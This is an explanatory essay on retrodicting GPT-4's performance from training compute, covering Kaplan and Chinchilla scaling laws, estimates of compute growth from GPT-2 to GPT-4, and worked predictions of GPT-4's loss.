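# Retrodicting GPT-4 from training compute and scaling laws

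## What does it mean to retrodict GPT-4 from compute?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it on 14 March 2023. To retrodict GPT-4 is to derive its abilities, after the fact, from information that people had before it existed. To retrodict it from compute, we imagine a forecaster in 2019 who learns only one fact about the future, which is how much computation later language models will use in training. The test is whether that forecaster would have predicted GPT-4's scores and roughly when a model would reach them. If so, projections of computing power would be a fair guide to the abilities of future models.

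### The terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that a training run uses. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 6N FLOP per training token. Processing the token takes about 2N, and computing how the parameters should change takes about 4N. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

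Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the reported figure is the average over a test text. If the text reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo", a model that gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The average can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict with certainty which colour a stranger will name as a favourite. Researchers call this floor the irreducible loss, and the rest, which more compute and data can remove, the reducible loss.

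A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of model size, data or compute. In the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted to compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so a loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.7 with ten times the compute and 2.4 with a hundred times.

People usually care more about a model's performance on downstream tasks, which are tasks other than next-token prediction, than about its loss. One example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

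### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. About half of the samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, but the model also wrote about fires burning under water. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, while people score more than 92%.

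GPT-3, a year later, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it "few-shot", putting a handful of solved examples into the prompt and doing no further training. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from real ones. It struggled with natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-2 mostly lacked few-shot ability, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes.

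GPT-4 takes images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still made simple reasoning errors and confidently stated falsehoods.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

Retrodicting GPT-4 from compute takes two steps. First, a scaling law predicts the model's loss from its training compute. Then a second fit, between the losses and test scores of earlier models, predicts its test scores from that loss.

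The first link holds only if the curve continues past the range that anyone has measured. The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had about 1.5 billion parameters. They saw no sign of the trend bending at that scale, though they warned that it must flatten before reaching zero. Brown and colleagues then extended it about 100 times further and found at most a slight departure. This is good evidence of a regularity, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for the power law as an open question, so forecasters have no theory that predicts where the curve stops.

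The developer also has to use the compute in the way the law assumes. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more, and the two will have different losses. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind found that its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat its 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of compute, because Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. A forecaster who knows only the total FLOP has to guess how the developer divided it between model size and text.

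A predicted loss also depends on the text used to measure it. The constants in a scaling law depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and Kaplan and colleagues say that those constants have no fundamental meaning. OpenAI reported GPT-4's final loss only on its own internal codebase, so outsiders have no published loss on ordinary web text to check a prediction against.

The second link rests on a remark by Brown and colleagues that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks". A forecaster needs a stronger relation, in which each level of loss corresponds to one score, or nearly, and which still holds at losses lower than any model has yet reached.

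GPT-3 shows how loose the first of these conditions is. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples in the prompt, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though its parameters and training loss were the same each time. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast posted online in February 2023, lists nearly equal losses for GPT-3 (2.002) and Gopher (1.993), yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 only 43.9%. Those losses were calculated from a formula, not measured, so errors in the formula may explain some of the mismatch, but a forecaster using it would have faced the same mismatch.

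Some tasks even run backwards for a while. On one called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

One can also skip loss and fit scores directly against compute, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. This doesn't require the missing loss figure, but the estimate then depends entirely on the shape of one score curve, and score curves are often less regular than loss curves.

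### Forecast, back-test, retrodiction

A forecast comes before the event. OpenAI's HumanEval prediction qualifies, because the company registered it before GPT-4 had finished training.

In a back-test, the analyst fits a method to earlier data and scores it on later data held out of the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this with compute, fitting a curve to all models below some compute limit, extrapolating to the most expensive model, and measuring the error. For the models and benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used roughly four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2. A back-test can still overstate a method's accuracy if the analyst tries several formulas and keeps the one that works. *Observational Scaling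 Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) guards against this by fitting on 47 models, testing on 30 others, and registering predictions for models that did not yet exist.

A retrodiction has the weakest protection, since whoever performs it knows the answer. Hindsight can enter through choices that look innocent.

One is the type of model. The usual method in 2019 was to train a general language model and then fine-tune it by training it further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 correctly answered only about 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions. In 2020 some researchers pointed out that doubling model size had gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, and argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A forecaster could reasonably have agreed with them. Giving a forecaster the compute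 of GPT-style models in particular therefore already reveals which approach won.

The choice of benchmark can also introduce hindsight. MMLU appeared in September 2020 and HumanEval in 2021, so a forecaster in 2019 could not have named either. Analysts pick them now because GPT-4's developers reported them. The choices of formula and prompting method carry the same risk. The Chinchilla scaling law dates from 2022, so a 2019 forecast that applies it uses three years of later research. OpenAI obtained GPT-4's score on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by prompting the model to write out its reasoning first, a technique that became standard only in 2022.

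Even the compute figure depends partly on hindsight. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the figure treated as true is an estimate that outsiders made after the release.

### Four forecasters

How hard the test is depends on what the forecaster may know, and four cases are worth keeping apart.

The 2019 information is everything researchers had published by the end of that year, plus the true compute figures. The main source is *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which reports results for four models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. LAMBADA accuracy rose with size from 46.0% to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. The paper describes the gains across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size gave roughly the same gain. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected further gains from more compute and data. *Forecasting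 Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) traces power laws in data and model size back to a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues. The forecaster would still have had to derive their own scaling law for language models, because Kaplan and colleagues did not publish theirs until January 2020.

The 2020 information also includes that law and the GPT-3 results. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and scored them on the same tasks, which gives the forecaster curves of score against size over three orders of magnitude. Since every model saw the same amount of text, the curves are little help in predicting the effect of using extra compute to train on more data.

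Just before GPT-4's release, an outsider had the Chinchilla formula and the MMLU scores of Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, but did not know how much compute GPT-4 had used. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post from that time, had to guess the compute by assuming that 2,000 to 15,000 graphics processors ran for one to six months. The outsider therefore knew far more than the imaginary forecaster of 2019 about how language models behave, but less about GPT-4's compute.

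The insider is OpenAI, which could train small models with the same methods as GPT-4. It predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval from models that used at most one thousandth. GPT-2 also used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's advantage therefore came less from extrapolating over a shorter range of compute than from using the same methods for the small models and GPT-4, which nobody working from published results could match.

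### What would count as success

In the strict sense, predicting "GPT-4-level" performance means naming a score on a particular test and coming close to the real one. In the loose sense, the forecaster need only predict that a general language model, without special training for the purpose, will pass professional exams and outscore most people who take them. The table gives some of the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for comparison. Benchmark scores are few-shot, except HumanEval, which is zero-shot.

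| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Test in use by end of 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | no |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1% | 67.0% | no |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% | no |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5% | 95.3% | yes |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 | yes |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 | yes |

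A retrodiction depends a good deal on which test it tries to predict. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing, and lower on the AMC 10. On the bar exam, a gain of 85 points moved the model from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th because so many human candidates score in between, so a modest error in the predicted points would become a large error in rank. On GSM-8K, compute alone cannot account for GPT-4's 92% because OpenAI mixed part of the benchmark's training questions into the model's training text.

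Post-training, in which developers adjust a model after it has learned to predict text, changes scores on some tests but not others. OpenAI found that it made no difference on average to GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 before post-training, and most of its gain came afterwards. Multiple-choice exams are therefore a fairer target for a forecast based on training compute.

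Retrodicting GPT-4 also requires deciding how to measure a prediction's error. *GPT-4 Predictions* forecast 78.9% on MMLU, which was 7.5 points below GPT-4's actual score and overestimated the number of wrong answers by about 55%. Near the top of a scale, the second figure is more informative.

Whether a forecast is "on time" is measured by the number of months between the predicted date and the real one. The real date can be either when training ended or when the public could use the model, seven months later. A forecaster who receives compute figures with dates attached already knows when a run of GPT-4's size will happen, and only has to predict how much compute the chosen score requires. The faster compute grows, the fewer months a given error in that prediction amounts to.

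Suppose the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, and a forecast falls 8 points short of the real score. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 40 points on the test, 8 points correspond to a fifth of an order of magnitude of compute, and the forecast is about five months late. If each tenfold increase adds only 10 points, the same shortfall makes the forecast more than a year and a half late.

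## How much did training compute grow between GPT-2 and GPT-4?

Training compute grew by a factor of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 in the about four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The range is wide because OpenAI never published the figure for either model. The figures below for the three later models come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
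|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2–4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80 to 150 times |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 times |

### Where the figures come from

The simplest way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6 FLOP. This works well for GPT-3 and PaLM because their developers published both numbers. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

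GPT-2's training compute can only be estimated, because OpenAI did not say how many passes it made through the training text. The 40 gigabytes of text come to about 10 billion tokens, so one pass with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The range in the table corresponds to 20 to 45 passes. As a cross-check, Epoch AI lists a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that Microsoft trained in 2021 at 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

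GPT-4's compute has to be estimated differently, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and data as well as its compute, citing competition and safety. One can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, puts that fraction at 30–50% for large runs. For GPT-4, the number of chips and the training time come from secondhand reporting. As an illustration, if the run lasted 90 days, the cluster would have had to sustain about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ in total. If the chips were Nvidia A100s, with a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, OpenAI would have needed between 17,000 and 29,000 of them.

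Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, a category with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. For GPT-4, that is 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch assigns the category by the kind of evidence available, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller. OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 on fewer than a thousand A100s at the bottom of the range and more than half a million at the top, and neither is plausible for a run of that length in 2022.

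For some later models whose developers published no useful details about training, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Using these estimates in a retrodiction would be circular, because it would mean predicting scores from a number derived from scores. The GPT-4 estimate avoids this problem because it is based on hardware and training duration.

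### Uneven growth

Training compute rose about a hundredfold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, then about seventyfold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The first jump was so large partly because GPT-2 used little compute by the standards of its time. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2019, at least 25 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI estimates that language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind around mid-2020, and that compute for the largest language models then grew about fivefold a year.

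Growth then looked slow. The largest run in Epoch's table by the end of 2021, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, used about three times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much as Titan. Someone extrapolating from the latest record-setting runs in mid-2020 would have expected compute to grow 30-fold a year or more, while someone doing so at the end of 2021 would have expected it to roughly double each year. Neither rate would have given an accurate estimate of GPT-4's compute.

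### The 3.4-month doubling

In 2019, the obvious source for a compute forecast was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez analyzed 15 well-known systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

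The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics processors for five to six days. Amodei and Hernandez estimated its training compute at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by assuming the processors ran at a third of their peak speed, and counting the operations directly gave nearly the same answer. They aimed to be within a factor of two or three for each system. The chart ends with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind published in October 2017, which used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

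Extending this trend to GPT-4 takes three steps:

1. From October 2017 to August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, is 58 months, or about 17 doublings.
2. Seventeen doublings multiply compute by about 137,000 (the exact number of doublings is 17.06).
3. AlphaGo Zero's 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP times 137,000 is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is about a thousand times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Because the extrapolation covers 17 doublings, the result is sensitive to small choices. The forecast is about 500 times too high with OpenAI's rounded figure of tenfold growth a year, and about 4,000 times too high if the extrapolation runs to GPT-4's public release in March 2023. It is far too high under any reasonable choice. Even if GPT-4's true compute were at the top of the 31-fold interval, the forecast would still be 30 times too high.

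The trend's error in timing is just as large. GPT-4 used about 140 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is just over seven doublings, or 24 months on the trend. The trend therefore predicted a run of GPT-4's size in October 2019. AlphaStar appeared that month and used less compute than AlphaGo Zero had two years earlier.

OpenAI's trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months had already failed by the end of 2019, and checking it against new systems could have shown this. OpenAI updated the analysis in November 2019, but it added only data from 1959 to 2012 and repeated the 3.4-month figure for the period since. The newest systems in the published trend were still from 2017.

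Amodei and Hernandez warned that we can't know from past trends how long a trend will last, and argued only that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop soon. They attributed some of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

### Why later measurements found slower growth

Alex Lyzhov made the first correction in 2021 by adding seven newer models to OpenAI's data. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 was more than two years.

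*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems going back to 1952 and counts only the compute used in each system's final training run, not earlier experiments. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010. The paper fits separate trends for ordinary and very large models after that. Compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022. The very large models, a small group starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, began two to three orders of magnitude higher, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval: 7.7 to 17.1 months).

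Amodei and Hernandez apparently did not make a mistake. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, roughly the period of the OpenAI analysis, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The two groups' overall estimates differ because of the years covered and how the very large models are treated.

Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that large companies started spending far more on a few flagship projects around 2015, over the alternative that a single trend slowed down after 2017. On their reading, a line drawn from ordinary models in 2012 to flagship models in 2017 is steeper than the long-run trend of either group because it combines steady growth with a one-time jump in budgets. Their evidence for the jump includes rough outside estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train, while GPT-3 cost $4.6 million three years later.

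I think the second reading better explains why the trend broke, but the division into two groups is fragile. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time for large models only slightly, though, from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2024 with three times as many estimates. It found that compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. For frontier models, those among the ten largest when released, growth was 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from that fit because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch's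 tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

Much of the thousandfold overshoot comes from starting with AlphaGo Zero, which was an atypical model. Applying the 3.4-month doubling to a more typical large model, such as Facebook's image-recognition network ResNeXt, which used 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in May 2018, would have given a forecast of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for August 2022, or 14 times too high. The slower rates are much more accurate even when starting from AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 9.9 months gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.4 times too low, and doubling every 5.7 months gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times too high.

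Epoch also tried to retrodict GPT-4's compute directly. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, a range that includes the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. However, the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4, which makes the match less impressive. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forecast made in mid-2020 could have come within a factor of about three of the estimate.

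### The argument from unaffordable training runs

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, has argued that the public evidence on scaling was consistent with the view that human-level AI was still far off. He recalls a few people reasoning, roughly, between 2018 and 2021 that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported, a training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. Because nobody could pay that, they concluded that the trend had to stop by then and that the field would enter a slump unless artificial general intelligence arrived first.

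Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) wrote that experiments growing at the rate it found "will quickly become unaffordable". According to Sevilla and colleagues, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated costs from the 3.4-month doubling time in 2022 and concluded that the growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing.

The $1 trillion figure comes from extrapolating the trend. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year, so if the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of the largest training runs grows about eightfold a year. Starting from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost reaches $1 trillion in late 2022. Starting from $5 million in 2018, in line with OpenAI's remark that the largest runs used hardware costing "single digit millions", it reaches $1 trillion in early 2024. OpenAI put the world's annual spending on hardware at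 $1 trillion, so the trend could not have lasted to 2025.

Actual costs rose much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumes a run of 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of both ranges, a run on 100,000 chips would have cost about $1.2 billion. The $1 trillion forecast was therefore too high by a factor of several hundred or more.

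Training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but that did not mean progress would stall, because growth could slow without collapsing. It slowed to four- or fivefold a year and stayed there, which was affordable and still enough to produce GPT-4. Cost remains a limit, but a more distant one. If the cost of the largest runs grows 2.4-fold a year, it will rise from $1 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in about 2032.

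The argument also depends on how much progress all that compute would have produced before the money ran out. The blog post *On AI and Compute* accepts researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that the trend would soon end, but considers what would follow if AI systems had by then overtaken the computing power of the brain. On the published trend, training runs would have passed GPT-4's scale in 2019 and reached a thousand times that scale by 2022. Someone who believed the trend would therefore have had reason to expect dramatic progress followed by a slump. Expecting long timelines to advanced AI also requires believing that the extra compute would not have been enough to reach it.

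Barnett is right that a careful reader of the published evidence could understandably have reached the wrong conclusion. He also agreed, when someone suggested it, that the people who predicted short timelines deserve credit for being right. The forecaster in the thought experiment avoids this problem because they are given the true compute figures and don't need the 3.4-month trend.

### How many months is an error in compute worth?

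A forecaster can still misjudge how much compute GPT-4's abilities require. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, an error by a factor *F* shifts the forecast date by 12 × ln *F* / ln *g* months. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The table uses the four- to fivefold range from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis.

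| Error in compute | Months at fourfold a year | Months at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 5 |
| 4 times | 12 | 10 |
| 10 times | 20 | 17 |
| 31 times | 30 | 26 |

A forecaster who thinks a given score requires ten times as much compute as it does will therefore predict it about a year and a half late. On the 3.4-month trend, the same error would delay the prediction by only 11 months, so a forecaster using that trend would have underestimated the effect of such mistakes. The last row applies to GPT-4's own compute. An error at the edge of Epoch's interval would shift the predicted date by more than two years, though the more plausible twofold or fourfold errors would shift it by between five months and a year.

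These conversions hold training methods fixed, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given score over time, so the same error corresponds to fewer months. The conversions also assume smooth growth, while developers release large models at irregular intervals. GPT-3 remained the largest language model in Epoch's table for 17 months, until Microsoft and Nvidia published Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. A forecast can get the trend right and still miss the date of a particular model by a year.

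## What loss did the scaling laws predict at GPT-4's compute?

From January 2020, a forecaster who knew that GPT-4 would use about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have used a published formula to predict its loss. The 2020 formula gives about 1.4, and the formula that replaced it in 2022 gives about 1.8, of which only 0.14 is reducible. The two losses are not comparable, because the researchers used different text and tokens. But one can compare how steeply the loss falls under each formula, and how much compute each way of training needs to reach the same loss.

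In the formulas below, L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute.

### Two laws from before 2020

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. For language, they took a collection of a billion words, trained models on slices of it from 0.1% to 40%, and looked for the best model size for each slice. The loss of the word-predicting models followed

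L ∝ 1 / D^0.066

so each doubling of the text cut the loss by a little over 4%. Models that predicted single characters had an exponent of about 0.094. These were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Changing the design moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope alone. Networks with four layers did about 1.5% worse than networks with two, for example, and improved at the same rate.

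This law does not include compute, but one can add it. The best model size grew as about D^0.7, where D is the amount of text. If compute C is proportional to model size times D, then C grew as about D^1.7 and the loss fell as about 1 / C^0.04.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together and proposed

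error = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

The formula adds one loss term for too little data and another for too small a model, and *c* is the loss that remains when both are gone. Enlarging the model without adding data therefore stops helping at some point, as does adding data without enlarging the model. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, and their largest text dataset had 100 million words. To test the formula, they fitted it on models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the rest with errors under 5%. This extrapolated over a factor of 128 in compute, while GPT-4 used 5,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2.

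### The law of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked with transformers, the network design that all the GPT models use. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They fitted a separate power law for each resource that can run short:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when the model is too small
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when there is too little text
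- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 when compute is the limit and the developer divides it in the best way

In the last formula, C is in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP are about 243,000 petaflop-days. Dividing 3.1 × 10⁸ by 243,000 gives 1,275, and raising that to the power 0.05 gives a predicted loss of 1.43.

The same steps give a loss of 2.27 for a model with one ten-thousandth of the compute, which is about GPT-2's level. The predicted loss at GPT-4's compute is 63% of that. This ratio does not depend on the constant, since 10,000 to the power −0.05 is 0.63.

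The prediction of 1.43 assumes training in small batches. A batch is the text a model processes between parameter updates. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel but waste some compute. At the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues considered a good compromise, a run needs about twice the compute to reach the same loss, so the predicted loss for GPT-4 rises to 1.48.

### A contradiction near a trillion parameters

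GPT-4's training compute is past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their compute law to fail. They had found that developers get the best results by spending most new compute on larger models, so the amount of text would grow only as C^0.27. The data law sets a lower limit on the loss for a given amount of text, and with text growing that slowly, the limit falls only as about 1 / C^0.03. The compute law has the loss falling faster, as 1 / C^0.05, so beyond some amount of compute it gives a loss below that limit.

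Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They also described the crossing as "many orders of magnitude away", but GPT-3, released four months later, used about a third of the compute they had estimated for it. GPT-4 used about 24 times that estimate, so it is past the crossing even if the estimate was ten times too low.

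They also conjectured that a model at the crossing has learned everything that can reliably be learned from text, which would make 1.7 the irreducible loss. Two years later, DeepMind's researchers fitted an irreducible loss of 1.69. The match may be luck, because the crossing is very uncertain and the figure depends heavily on how the text is tokenized.

The likeliest cause of the contradiction concerns how many times a model reads its text. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post that projects GPT-3's results to larger models, explains it this way. Larger models learn more from each reading, so they need fewer passes through the same text. The compute law includes the savings from that trend, but the savings must end when a model needs only one pass. Beyond that point, a forecaster should use the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted to model size and text jointly,

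L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

and set compute to 6ND, the cost of a single pass.

At GPT-4's compute, the lowest loss this formula allows is 1.38, with 1.9 trillion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. With the constants from the separate laws for size and data, the minimum is 1.45. The contradiction therefore hardly changes the predicted loss, but it does change which model a developer should build. Under the compute law, the best model would have had about 7 trillion parameters and trained on only 500 billion tokens of text.

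The post credits the explanation to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which has a section on the inconsistency. That paper also added the floor that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas lack, by having only the reducible part of the loss follow a power law:

L − L∞ ∝ 1 / C^β

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, which the researchers fitted separately for each kind of data except language. The reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For language, they plotted only the full loss, using the GPT-3 results. A forecaster at the end of 2020 therefore had the right form of law for text but no fitted value of L∞.

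### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
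- They fixed the compute at nine levels between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size at each level, and located the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

Under all three methods, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text.

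The fitted formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

This equation has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2019. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little training text.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the penalty for limited size is 0.06 and the penalty for limited text is 0.25, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.31. Making GPT-3 larger without training it on more text could have removed at most 0.06 of that.

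The split of GPT-4's compute between parameters and training tokens is not public, so this calculation assumes Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters, the compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², which gives 420 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens. The penalties for finite parameters and finite data are 0.045 and 0.099, so the predicted reducible loss is 0.14, less than half of GPT-3's.

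The table gives both laws' predictions at the compute of the three GPT models. The Chinchilla columns assume 20 tokens per parameter, so the reducible loss at GPT-3's compute is 0.27, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3 itself.

| Compute (FLOP) | Model with about that compute | Total loss, 2020 law | Total loss, Chinchilla law | Reducible loss, Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 0.58 |
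| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 1.77 | 1.96 | 0.27 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 1.43 | 1.83 | 0.14 |

The equal values in the top row are a coincidence. When compute increases ten-thousandfold, the total loss falls to 63% of its starting value under the 2020 law but only to 81% under the Chinchilla law, because most of the loss that remains under that law is irreducible. The reducible part falls to a quarter.

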